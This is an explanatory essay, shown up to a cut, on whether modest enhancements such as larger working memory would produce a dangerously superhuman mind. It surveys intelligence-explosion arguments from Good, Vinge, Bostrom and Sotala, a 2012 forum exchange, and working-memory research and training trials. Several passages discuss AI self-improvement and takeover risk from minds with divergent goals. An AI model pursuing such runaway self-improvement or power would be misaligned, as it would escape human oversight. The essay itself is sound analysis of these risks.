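# Would modest cognitive enhancements produce a dangerously superhuman mind?

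## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

A modest cognitive enhancement is a change to one faculty of a human-like mind that leaves the rest of its design unchanged. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed such changes mostly in arguments about superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains of interest. Some think a small improvement in the right place would produce a mind far beyond any human's, and that this mind could improve itself further and would be dangerous. Others think it would make a person somewhat better at some things until another limitation prevented further gains.

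The usual thought experiment changes one thing about an ordinary capable adult, say a 40-year-old engineer. In one version, she can hold twice as many ideas in mind at once. In another, she can accurately recall anything she has ever learned or experienced whenever she wants. In a third, she weighs evidence without error, so that the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time and each new fact shifts her opinion by the right amount. She keeps the same drives, speed of thought and 24 hours a day. The question is how much more she can do, and whether anyone should worry about her.

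### The argument in four steps

Those who think the answer is "a great deal" and "yes" need four claims:

1. Human mental limits are accidents of biology.
2. Relaxing one of those limits modestly yields a large gain in general ability.
3. That gain makes further gains possible.
4. The resulting mind is dangerous.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the first claim in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book. He called the human level of intelligence a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" because it reflects such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known statement of the larger argument, *Superintelligence* (2014). In a line reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth, he calls humans "the stupidest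 possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says they filled that niche because they got there first.

The birth canal may explain why brains stopped growing, but that does not show that a bigger brain would have worked better. The statistician I. J. Good had already noticed this problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He offered some mechanical reasons why people are not much cleverer. The neuron may be as small as it can be without too much noise, and the head as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. But he also raised the possibility that a brain above a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would meet "insuperable problems of organisation", which would limit even a mind without a skull. He thought other explanations more acceptable.

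The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is contentious because of the word "modestly". In his chapter, Muehlhauser points out that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a mouse. This suggests that small differences between brains can matter a lot, and perhaps that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. It doesn't show how much a single change to one faculty would increase anyone's intelligence.

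The third claim moves the argument from a clever mind to an intelligence explosion, a process in which gains in intelligence cause further gains until the result is far above the human level. The fourth claim requires something besides intelligence. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. Sotala thinks the crucial risk comes from minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's and who end up with more optimization power than humanity has.

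Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, human memory may well be an accident of biology, yet repairing it may achieve little. Bostrom seems to think this about one version of the thought experiment, in which people suggest brain implants that would give perfect recall and fast arithmetic. Katja Grace, who ran a 2014 reading group on the book, summarises the relevant chapter in *SRG 4* as saying that such implants look unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks and partly because our brains probably have other bottlenecks.

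A large gain in ability may also occur without leading to further gains. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who believe in an intelligence explosion, concede in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that an AI with enough general intelligence to run a household might still be useless in an AI laboratory. Growth would then continue at the pace of human thought. One participant in Grace's reading group gave the example of an ultraintelligent wasp, which could far surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computing machine.

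A mind that keeps improving need not be dangerous if its goals are decent or the rest of the world stays stronger. People on both sides tend to forget that disproving an intelligence explosion would not rule out danger either. Sotala warns that digital minds could be dangerous even if they develop over years or decades.

### Memory, intelligence and what IQ measures

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. People use it to multiply 47 by 36 without paper. Psychologists measure it in units called chunks, and commonly put the limit for adults at about four. Practice can make each chunk hold more information. The digits 1-7-8-9-1-9-4-5 are eight chunks to a small child but two, 1789 and 1945, to anyone who knows some European history. A person could therefore hold more in working memory by having either more chunks or bigger ones, and ordinary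 education already provides bigger ones.

Long-term memory holds everything else a person knows, from the French Revolution to how to ride a bicycle. Its capacity is vast by comparison, but much of experience is never stored properly, and people can't always recall what is stored. Perfect recall would remove these limits but would not increase the four chunks that working memory can hold.

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Testers measure it with puzzles, typically a grid of shapes with one missing. People who do well on these puzzles also tend to do well on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and the general factor, or g, is the statistical factor that reflects this tendency. It describes how people differ from one another, and is not a part of the brain that could be enlarged. A correlation across a population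 also doesn't show that raising one ability in one person would raise the others.

IQ scores have a similar limitation, because they show only how people rank against each other. To build the scale, testers give the same questions to a large sample, put the results in order, and assign numbers so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, equals 15 points. A score of 130 therefore means "higher than about 98% of people", and 145 means roughly one person in 740. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with 100, and nobody can say whether the step from 100 to 130 is the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 160. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so a higher score would not correspond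 to anyone's rank.

"Twice as intelligent" therefore has no fixed meaning, although "twice the working memory" has a fairly clear one. Much of the dispute comes from people using the two phrases interchangeably.

AI researchers often prefer a definition that does not mention people. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* recounts how Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared some seventy definitions and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. The more reward it can collect across all possible environments, the more intelligent it is. This yields an absolute number in principle, but nobody can calculate it. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's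 book is its thin treatment of what intelligence is.

### Which kind of superintelligence?

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading-group notes, Grace compares these to ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

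The enhanced engineer has no extra hours and no copies of herself, so any gain has to come from the quality of her thinking. This kind of improvement is the hardest to reason about. Grace observes that a person running at ten times normal speed would presumably find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but that it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor".

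The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made much the same distinction earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls mere speed "weak superhumanity" and asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast. He doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, but adds that the result might be different if somebody had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Bostrom illustrates quality with similar examples, including animals that cannot reach human abilities however intensely people train them, and people with a specific deficit, for instance in social understanding.

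Nobody can tell from these examples how much difference a modest enhancement would make. Getting from dog to human involved language and a great deal of other rewiring. Two or four extra chunks might be a step of that kind, or they might only slightly improve the kind of mind we already have.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces a version of the idea that machines might learn, improve and take over to Alan Turing in 1951. Good's 1962 essay already clearly links a small improvement to an enormous result. Good supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would buy one with that of the baby Newton, which people could educate and set to designing a better machine.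 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, Good thought the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. Three years later, Good gave the self-improvement argument its famous form and coined the phrase "intelligence explosion".

Vinge gave human enhancement a more central role in his 1993 essay, which included better biology and closer links between people and computers among four routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought it very likely that building on human minds would be easier than building AI from nothing, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". But it was not obviously safer. Humans have evolved to be competitive over millions of years, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This concern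 applies directly to the engineer, because she keeps all her old motives.

By 2012 the argument had come to rely on lists of the advantages digital minds might have. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published one that year, participants in an online forum argued about working memory in particular, and Sotala's survey sorted the advantages into four groups. Only some of these advantages have a counterpart in the thought experiment.

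| Sotala's group | What it contains | Nearest counterpart in the enhanced adult |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster serial thought, more parallel processing, more memory | Larger working memory, perhaps perfect recall |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms, new mental modules, editable motivation | None |
| Co-operation | Copying, perfect co-operation, better communication, sharing of skills | None |
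| Absence of human handicaps | Freedom from faulty heuristics, human-centred assumptions and socially convenient beliefs | Error-free weighing of evidence |

Working memory is on the list because of an argument Sotala makes from Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a task runs on many processors. If a fraction *f* of the task can run in parallel on *n* processors, the speedup is 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*n*). With nine tenths of the work in parallel, a thousand processors make the task only about ten times faster, because the remaining tenth must run step by step. Extra parallel hardware may therefore add little speed, but Sotala suggests that it could act as "something like a greater working memory", letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a decision. This is a conjecture about machines, and the evidence for it is indirect. Brain size seems to correlate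 with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

The two groups without a counterpart are substantial. Sotala reports that performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A mind that can rewrite its own algorithms has access to gains of that kind, at least on some problems, and the engineer does not. Sotala calls the extent to which digital minds could realise these advantages an open question. Nearly all of the advantages require minds that are easy to modify, which seems plausible if general intelligence rests on a compact theory. If it is a collection of specialised tricks, each improvement may be slow and separate.

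Bostrom's book gathered these strands in 2014 and brought them to a wide readership. In Grace's reading group that autumn, someone replaced the machine in Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" and asked whether the argument still worked. One reply was that "far surpass" is too vague to support the conclusion. Another was that a human three standard deviations above John von Neumann, the mathematician whom colleagues regarded as about as clever as people get, could perhaps master any one field better than anyone alive, but would lack the time and memory to master them all. Perfect recall would help with the memory limit.

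The modest-enhancement argument appears briefly in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to its page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, "even small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages", and these can compound very quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need this argument for their own case, however, because they expect AI's advantages to be "anything but small".

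## How much better would a mind reason if it could hold more ideas at once?

People who argue that a small change to a mind would have a huge effect most often choose working memory as their example. One of the boldest versions of this argument appeared in 2012, in the comments under Karnofsky's essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The essay explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, which Muehlhauser then directed. Karnofsky objected, among other things, to the institute's assumption that an advanced AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals. He thought it might instead be a tool like Google Maps, which works out routes and leaves the driving to a person.

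kalla724, a neuroscientist who specialises in synapses, agreed with that complaint and also complained, in *All of kalla724's Comments + Replies*, that the institute had assumed superintelligent AI would arrive before superhumanly intelligent people. kalla724 expected people with hugely enhanced intelligence and ordinary human motives to come first, and considered them the more pressing problem.

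When another reader asked for more, kalla724 gave the example of an implant that added "spaces" to working memory. According to kalla724, it would produce a human "capable of thinking far beyond any unenhanced human", who would make connections that are impossible for everyone else as well as thinking the usual thoughts faster. A reader called Dustin liked the idea but wondered how superior someone with two or three times the working memory would be. He also asked whether people already differ in working memory and, if so, how superior the ones with more of it are.

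kalla724 answered that people have very similar amounts, and that capacity seems to be the bottleneck of fluid intelligence. Much of what people learn might even consist of ways around the bottleneck. Adding a chunk would be somewhat like adding a qubit to a quantum computer, where each extra qubit doubles the number of values needed to describe the machine's state. If four chunks give 2⁴ units of fluid intelligence, five would give 2⁵, or twice as much. By the same rule, a person with eight chunks would have 16 times the fluid intelligence of a person with four, and a person with twelve would have 256 times as much.

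Other readers were divided. JoshuaZ called this an "essentially uncontroversial and correct summary" of what many researchers think about working memory. jsteinhardt doubted that it was either, and especially questioned the claim of exponential growth, because it was unclear what a chunk is and the effort of manipulating chunks might itself grow exponentially with their number. kalla724 then conceded that nobody knows whether working memory is a store at all or just attention applied to long-term memory, and that the scenario was "just one I pulled from thin air as an example". kalla724's larger point was that neuroscientists were learning to read and control single neurons with light, so enhanced brains would come long before general AI. So far, AI has advanced faster than brain enhancement.

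Two more critics thought the extra chunks would matter less than kalla724 supposed. One, jacob_cannell, said that working memory slots were roughly like the registers in a processor, and that "more registers does not entail superpowers". The other, private_messaging, thought that some top physicists and mathematicians already have several times the normal working memory and produce much of the progress in science. But private_messaging thought extra working memory would help little in fields like economics, because the depth of a prediction grows only with the logarithm of the computing power used to make it.

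One stroke survivor in these discussions recalled being able to repeat back no more than two or three items from a list for a while after the stroke. The survivor could no longer follow complex arguments or solve logic puzzles with a level of indirection, and would lose track of a sentence's topic halfway through. These abilities returned as the ability to hold things in mind recovered. The survivor often thought that if the improvement could continue past the old level, they would become cleverer than before the stroke. The reliability of the survivor's memory seemed to improve more than the number of items it could hold.

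The survivor pointed out that the stroke had damaged other parts of the brain too, so it is hard to tell which damage caused which effects. We also can't infer much about the effect of having more of a faculty from the effect of losing it. For example, losing a wheel makes a car nearly useless, but adding a fifth doesn't improve it.

### Counting the combinations

The doubling rule has a mathematical basis, because the number of ways to combine ideas grows much faster than the number of ideas. Suppose the engineer from the thought experiment is working out why a bridge is cracking and has four facts in mind: the temperature, the traffic, the age of the steel and a recent repair. She can ask about pairs (does heat matter more under heavy traffic?), about any subset of the facts, or about the order in which things happened. For *n* facts there are *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, 2ⁿ subsets (including the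 empty one) and *n*! orderings.

| Facts held at once | Pairs | Subsets | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | 256 | 40,320 |

The rule in the 2012 exchange matches the growth in subsets, but no one in the exchange explains why intelligence should grow with the number of subsets rather than pairs or orderings. The choice matters because going from four chunks to eight multiplies the pairs by less than five, the subsets by 16 and the orderings by 1,680.

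These numbers also count only the combinations a mind could represent. The engineer has to find a combination to benefit from it, and a larger space takes longer to search. Suppose she can check ten combinations a second. With four facts, she gets through every subset in under two seconds and every ordering in about two and a half. With eight, the subsets take 26 seconds and the orderings more than an hour. She still checks ten combinations a second, so if every subset is equally likely to be useful, she finds useful ones no more often than before. But some of the combinations she checks are ones she could not have thought of when she could hold only four facts. How much this helps depends on whether the best ideas tend to be among those larger combinations.

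One reader of Bostrom's book suggested that human working memory is so small because holding more items would require more searching. If the brain compares each item with every other, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so going from five items to nine about triples it. If the brain tries every arrangement, the same step multiplies the work by about 3,000. A brain with enough extra parallel circuitry could handle the added work, but then the enhancement would change more than one faculty.

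People search selectively. jacob_cannell observed that chess players improve over the years by as much as a chess program would if its search became exponentially better, and that they do it mainly by learning patterns. Players use working memory to keep track of the line of moves they are considering, and patterns to choose which lines to consider. More working memory helps a player who already chooses well, but it may only give a poor player more bad moves to consider.

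The rule is also hard to test, because "units of fluid intelligence" don't exist and IQ scores are only ranks. A more useful measure is the most complicated problem a person can solve.

Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) measured something close to this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* They asked academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data to interpret interactions shown in bar charts. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference also depends on whether the cakes have icing, and so on. The study used interactions because a person must consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and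 did no better than chance on five-way ones. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables at once.

If an extra chunk let people handle a fifth variable, the gain could look small, because they would only move from four-way to five-way interactions, or large, because the structure they could grasp would have twice as many parts. Four variables with two values each produce 16 possible situations, and five produce 32. People might not have much use for this ability, though. Engineers who test many factors at once usually assume that interactions among four or five of them are small enough to ignore, and this assumption usually works.

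### More slots or bigger chunks?

The idea of adding a chunk to working memory assumes that it has slots. Jeff Rouder, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, defended this view after an experiment with Nelson Cowan (Medical Xpress, 2008). He compared working memory to a computer's registers, with each object taking up one register and each person having a fixed number.

In experiments of this kind, people glance at a set of coloured squares and later say whether one of them has changed. Someone who holds *k* of *N* squares in mind knows the answer with probability *k*/*N* and guesses the rest of the time. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate corrects for guessing, and multiplying the result by *N* gives the estimated capacity. If a person looking at eight squares detects 60% of the changes and wrongly reports a change 10% of the time, the estimate is 8 ×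 (0.6 − 0.1), or four squares.

Other psychologists think working memory has no slots. *Changing Concepts of Working Memory* (Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays, 2014) describes models in which people spread a limited resource over everything they are trying to remember, so they remember each item less precisely as the number of items grows. On this view, an enhancement would make people remember every item more precisely rather than add a fifth item to the original four. This seems closer to what the stroke survivor reported. It also makes the doubling rule harder to apply, because there is no longer a whole number to put in the exponent.

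Even if the number of slots is fixed, the amount each one holds can grow. In *Learning increasingly complex ideas may amount to forming larger effective chunk sizes*, Matuschak suggests that a complex idea may be hard to learn partly because its components overflow working memory, and that people may come to understand it by packing those components into large enough chunks. The psychologist George Miller proposed something similar in 1956, when he wrote that memorising might simply be forming chunks until few enough remain to recall.

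Whole fields also condense ideas to make them easier to hold in mind. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had twenty equations in 1865. Oliver Heaviside later used vector notation to rewrite its core as four, which a physics student can now keep in mind all at once. Pictures can also help. A closed ring of gears turns only if it has an even number of gears. This takes some effort to follow in words, but a drawing of three interlocked gears makes it obvious.

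If study doubles what each of the engineer's four chunks holds, she has as much in mind as someone with eight chunks of the original size. But bigger chunks help only in the subject she studied, while extra slots would help in every subject, including those that nobody has organised yet.

The limit may do the most harm in new subjects. *Draft/WIP*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the number of chunks people can hold limits the theories they can build. It starts from research debt, the burden that accumulates when researchers publish results without making them easy to absorb. Better explanations would reduce this debt. But somebody first has to notice the pattern while its parts are still separate and there is no notation for it, and a person with eight chunks might notice patterns that others have to wait for. This benefit is more plausible than a doubling of intelligence, though nobody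 has measured it.

### Running the world in one's head

Sotala explains more specifically how extra working memory could help. When experts face a situation they don't recognise, they run a mental simulation, imagining how it came about or what would happen if they took some action. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters and other professionals, found that these simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. He suspected that working memory limits them to this size.

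Klein describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate) and a few transitions, and got much of it right. His main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and mostly followed their ideology. Sotala argues that adding the government's caution as a fourth variable might have made the professor's simulation considerably more accurate, and that, more generally, a few more variables could make predictions much better. Sotala also finds support for this view in the success of unusually good amateur forecasters.

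The Polish example shows that considering one more variable can matter a lot, but it is weak evidence about working memory, because the weaker experts and the professor all seem to have lacked knowledge. The weaker experts could surely hold three things in mind, but they did not know that the exchange rate was relevant or how to connect it to the other factors. The professor might well have had room for a fourth factor, but he had taken the government at its word.

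Longer simulations also accumulate errors. If a forecaster gets each step right 90% of the time, she has a 53% chance of getting six in a row right and a 28% chance of getting twelve. To simulate twelve steps as reliably as six, she would need to get each one right about 95% of the time, and more working memory might or might not help with that. Some systems set a harder limit. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about twenty days, which is the logarithmic payoff private_messaging had in mind. Sotala accepts that there are such limits but sees no reason to think humans are particularly close to them.

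Experts also simulate less than one might think. Sotala takes another case from Klein, in which a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He had unconsciously compared the scene with the many fires he had seen before, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Novices are more likely to deliberate carefully over all the options. An expert has learned which few cues matter, and gains nothing from considering more than the decision requires.

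The enhanced engineer would therefore benefit most when she has no experience to draw on, but many things would still be too complicated for her. Sotala notes that no single person can comprehend the whole design of a modern airliner or operating system, and suggests that a mind able to take in more of the world's complexity might predict better in at least some domains. That may well be true of an AI that can handle thousands of variables. But a person who can hold eight chunks in mind would be hardly any closer to comprehending an airliner's design than a person who can hold four.

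Sotala also warns that adding RAM to a computer running a simulated human brain would not give the simulated person more working memory. Differences in working memory between people may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, as Nash Unsworth and Randall Engle proposed in 2007. This skill could depend on how the brain's networks connect, which would make it more a matter of software than of hardware. Doubling the engineer's working memory might then require redesigning much of how she pays attention.

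### What the link with intelligence can tell us

The best evidence that working memory matters for reasoning is that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. A common test of working memory presents a letter, then a sum to check, then another letter and another sum, after which the person has to recall the letters in order. Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal (1990) gave batteries of memory and reasoning tests to more than 2,000 US Air Force recruits. They found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between the two abilities, and called their paper *Reasoning Ability Is (Little More Than) Working-Memory Capacity?!*

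Later estimates vary widely. In *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005), Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined the results of 86 samples and found a correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues (2005) criticised their method, reanalysed the evidence and got 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, which is 23% for the lower estimate and 72% for the higher one. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers correlate individual tests or the factors that several tests have in common. Each test has quirks that lower its correlation with other tests, and these affect a common factor less.

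Even with a 72% overlap, Oberauer and colleagues did not think working memory and intelligence were the same. Intelligence tests separate into verbal and numerical abilities, but working memory tests seem to measure a single capacity whether they use words or numbers. The researchers explained this by saying that verbal reasoning draws on knowledge of language and numerical reasoning on knowledge of mathematics, while working memory is a part of the mind's architecture that serves both. If they are right, enlarging the engineer's working memory would not add to her knowledge.

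Whether more working memory would improve her reasoning depends on why the two are correlated. More working memory may cause better reasoning, but good control of attention may cause both, and clever people may also do well on memory tests because they think of better strategies. The table below gives the expected gain in fluid intelligence, in IQ points, from raising a person's working memory by two standard deviations, assuming a linear relationship. For example, if the correlation is 0.85 and entirely causal, the gain is 2 × 0.85 × 15, or about 26 points.

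| How much of the correlation is causal | Correlation of 0.48 | Correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14 points | 26 points |
| Half of it | 7 points | 13 points |
| None of it | 0 points | 0 points |

The top row also applies to Dustin's other question, about people who already have more working memory than the rest of us. People two standard deviations above average in working memory should, on average, score 14 to 26 points above average in fluid intelligence, whatever causes the link. The lower rows matter only for interventions. If working memory tests mostly measure the ability to ignore distractions, as Unsworth and Engle's theory suggests, then the gain from adding slots without improving this ability would be near the bottom of the table. Louis Matzel and Stefan Kolata (2010) report that mice show a similar link between working memory and general learning ability, and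 that researchers can manipulate a single component in mice, such as selective attention, to see what changes. The human evidence comes mostly from training and brain stimulation.

Doubling working memory would be a bigger change than two standard deviations. Suppose adults hold four chunks on average, with a standard deviation of about one chunk. Eight chunks would then be four standard deviations above average, which would add 51 IQ points under the most generous assumptions. An average person would reach an IQ of 151, as about one person in 3,000 already does. If the engineer began at 115, she would reach 166, a level shared by about one person in 185,000, or some 40,000 people worldwide.

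These would be extraordinary gains for the person, but they fall far short of "far beyond any unenhanced human". The estimate's weakness is that it extends a straight line well past the range of the people measured. Reasoning could suddenly jump at some capacity nobody has ever had, or it could level off. The doubling rule predicts a jump, but the correlations give no reason to expect one.

### Paper, computers and universal explainers

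People have worked around the limits of working memory for as long as they have written things down. A stroke survivor, apparently the same one, recalled reinventing the list about two weeks into recovery and suddenly feeling enormously smarter. If a list can help that much, pen, paper and a laptop may already have given the engineer most of the benefit expected from the implant.

The physicist David Deutsch takes this much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that humans are "universal explainers". He starts from a result in computer science, that any general-purpose computer can run any program another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the human capacity to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but he argues that people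 can make up for both with technology. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan has proposed a similar idea, called the General Intelligence Theorem.

If Deutsch is right, doubling the engineer's working memory would help her understand things sooner, but would not let her understand anything that was previously beyond her. People who agree point out that human civilisation can build rockets and send messages around the planet, which chimpanzees will never do. They add that it is hard to name anything useful that a superintelligence could do and humanity never could. Some of them also believe that almost anybody could understand a theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao if they spent the rest of their life on it and could consult experts when they got stuck.

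Critics answer that some people could never learn quantum physics, however long they tried. Defenders reply that a broken laptop doesn't disprove that computers are universal, and that slow learners might only need more time. No failure can count against the theory unless there is a time limit, and then the dispute is about how long learning takes, which a claim about what is possible in principle can't settle.

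A person can carry out any computer program with pencil and paper, one step at a time, but some programs would take too long to finish. If an AI model performs 100 billion multiplications to produce a word, someone doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to produce the same word, and might still not understand why it was the right one. Go players face a milder version of this problem. Sometimes the best available explanation for why one move beats another is that the strongest program ranks it higher.

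Another limitation of paper is that the items on it don't interact. A notebook can store a thousand facts, but the engineer still has to read them into her four chunks of working memory before she can relate them to each other. Suppose she has written down eight facts and looks at four at a time. With well-chosen groups, she can see every pair together in six looks and every set of three in 14. Seeing every set of four takes 70 looks, or about 12 minutes at ten seconds each. She can't see five together unless she first merges some into a bigger chunk.

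So paper can easily replace working memory when the important relations involve two or three things, but it is a poor replacement when they involve five or more and can't be broken down. Many large problems can be broken down. To find out whether an even number of eight statements are true, the engineer has to check all eight, but she can take them one at a time and remember only whether the count of true statements so far is odd or even. Long multiplication works similarly. Halford's five-way interactions were difficult because they couldn't be broken down this way, and participants failed even with the charts in front of them.

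Computers help with some of these cases. Sotala mentions computer models that already use thousands or tens of thousands of variables, and a statistics package can quickly estimate a five-way interaction. The engineer can use the estimate to design a better bridge even if she can't picture the interaction. But a program can search every group of five facts for interesting ones only if she can specify what makes a group interesting, and in the early stages of a new problem she usually can't.

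Even if Deutsch were entirely right, an AI that understood nothing beyond human reach could still leave humanity far behind by running a thousand times faster or in a thousand copies. The engineer has neither advantage. If the universal explainer view is correct, her enhancement only saves her time, and Amdahl's law limits how much. Suppose she spends 30% of her working day rereading notes, redrawing diagrams and recovering lost trains of thought. An enhancement that eliminated all of this would make her about 1.4 times as productive. For an enhancement to make her ten times as productive, she would have to be losing 90% of her day to a shortage of working memory.

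## What has happened when working memory was increased in people and in AI systems?

Psychologists have tried to increase people's working memory with practice, electrical stimulation and drugs, because correlations can't show whether more working memory causes better reasoning. AI developers have built language models that can take in several hundred times as much text at once as those of 2020. This is the closest anyone has come to carrying out the thought experiment, although the text a model takes in only partly resembles a person's working memory.

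### Practising the n-back task

The best-known training task is the dual n-back. A square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter, and three seconds later another square and letter follow. If *n* is 2, the person presses one key when the square's position matches the one two steps earlier, and another key when the letter does. The program raises *n* when the person does well and lowers it when they do badly, so the task stays hard.

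Jaeggi and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that working memory training made people better at unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and that more training helped more. About 70 young adults took two intelligence tests. Between the tests, half of them trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions, and the rest did no training. The trained groups' scores rose by 0.68 standard deviations (SDs), or about 10 IQ points, though people usually improve a little just from taking such a test twice. According to Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training explained 7% of the variance in intelligence scores.

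Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, pointed out that Jaeggi's team had combined four separate experiments, with as few as seven people in a group. The experiments used two different intelligence tests, and one group had twenty minutes to solve 29 puzzles while some other groups had ten minutes for the same puzzles. In the 8-session and 12-session experiments, the trained groups did not gain significantly more than the comparison groups. The comparison groups had done nothing that might lead them to expect a better score, so motivation could explain some of the difference between trained and untrained people.

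Redick and colleagues then ran a stricter trial with 73 young adults. Twenty-four practised the dual n-back for 20 sessions. Another 29 practised searching for a letter F among Es and Ts, which is equally demanding but makes little use of working memory. The remaining 20 did no practice. Everyone took 17 tests before, during and after the training period, eight of which measured fluid intelligence. Both trained groups became much better at what they had practised, but neither gained more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The trial had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

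Many of the n-back trainees felt sharper anyway. Ten of the 23 said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, and one mentioned memorising orders at work. Only five of the other 49 participants said the same. An enhanced person's impression of being cleverer is therefore poor evidence that they are, and a trial needs a comparison group that also expects to improve.

Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, got much the same result with a different comparison task, tracking moving objects. Six months later, their trainees were still better at the trained tasks but did no better than untrained people on the other tests.

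### Does the practice transfer?

In psychology, transfer is improvement on tasks that people did not train on. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as another memory test. Far transfer, which the case for enhancement depends on, is improvement on quite different tasks, such as reasoning puzzles or arithmetic.

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. In Hagemann and colleagues' summary of the results, people who trained their working memory improved more than comparison groups that did some other training, by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, 0.3 on other working memory tests, and less than 0.1 on tests of intelligence, reading and arithmetic.

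The choice of comparison group explains most of the disagreement. An earlier analysis by two of the same researchers found a gain of 0.38 standard deviations on nonverbal tests when the comparison group did nothing, and no gain when it did another activity. *Cognitive training does not enhance general cognition* (Sala and Gobet, 2019) discusses a more optimistic analysis, which found that n-back practice has a small but significant effect on fluid intelligence. That effect also falls close to zero in the studies with active comparison groups. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern in research on music lessons, and little evidence that chess or video games make people more intelligent.

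Small samples made the early results look better than they were. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, found that the typical study had about 20 people per group, so only an effect of 0.8 or 0.9 SDs was likely to reach significance. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 SDs would require around 175 people per group. When researchers run many small studies and publish mostly the significant ones, the published effects are too large. After correcting for this and for placebo effects, Sala and colleagues estimated far transfer at zero for children, adults and older people.

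Newer work supports them. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combines 33 comparisons covering 2,729 participants and estimates the effect of cognitive training on fluid intelligence at 0.007 SDs, or about a tenth of an IQ point. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.8.

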